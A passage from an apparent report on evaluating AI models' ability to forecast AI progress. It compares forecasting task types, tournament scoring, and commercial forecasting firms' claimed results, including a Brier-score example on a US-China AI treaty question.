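| When a benchmark will reach a score | One date | No |
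| What the best score will be on a date | One number | No |
| How an experiment will turn out | One number | No |
| Which of two ideas will do better | A choice | No |
| What researchers will publish next | Five ideas | No |

CUSP does collect a confidence level with its date answers, but one confidence level doesn't show how likely the model thinks each month is.

Of these tasks, predicting an experiment's result involves the fewest outside factors. The model is given the program and the proposed change, and the result usually arrives within minutes or days. A benchmark record also depends on which companies release models, how hard they try on the test and when they publish. Adoption depends further on prices, regulation and the habits of millions of people. A model's success at ranking experiments is therefore weak evidence that it can forecast adoption well.

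None of these studies asked models to forecast AI revenue or adoption. A tester could give current models new questions like those in the AI Digest survey, about half of which covered real-world effects such as revenue.

The main forecasting tournaments do not provide separate scores for AI-progress questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports results for bots and professional forecasters as season averages across all topics. Such averages can hide large differences between topics. For example, all the models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* were more accurate on politics than on economics and finance.

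The strongest claims for commercial forecasting systems are mostly about finance. Astral Codex Ten reports that Preseen's system beat every human in a Metaculus contest on financial markets, and that the company says it turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. FutureSearch claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%. Mantic's system has placed well in the Metaculus Cup, which covers many topics. These results may reflect real skill, but none of them is a score on AI questions alone. It is unclear whether any of the three companies, or Metaculus, has scored enough AI questions to calculate a useful score.

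In the same article, the blogger asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty that slows AI and verifies compliance by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch gave a probability of 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Neither answer convinced the blogger, partly because AI experts have sometimes predicted AI better than superforecasters. If there is no treaty, the forecasts will have Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0005, which are too close to show which system was better.
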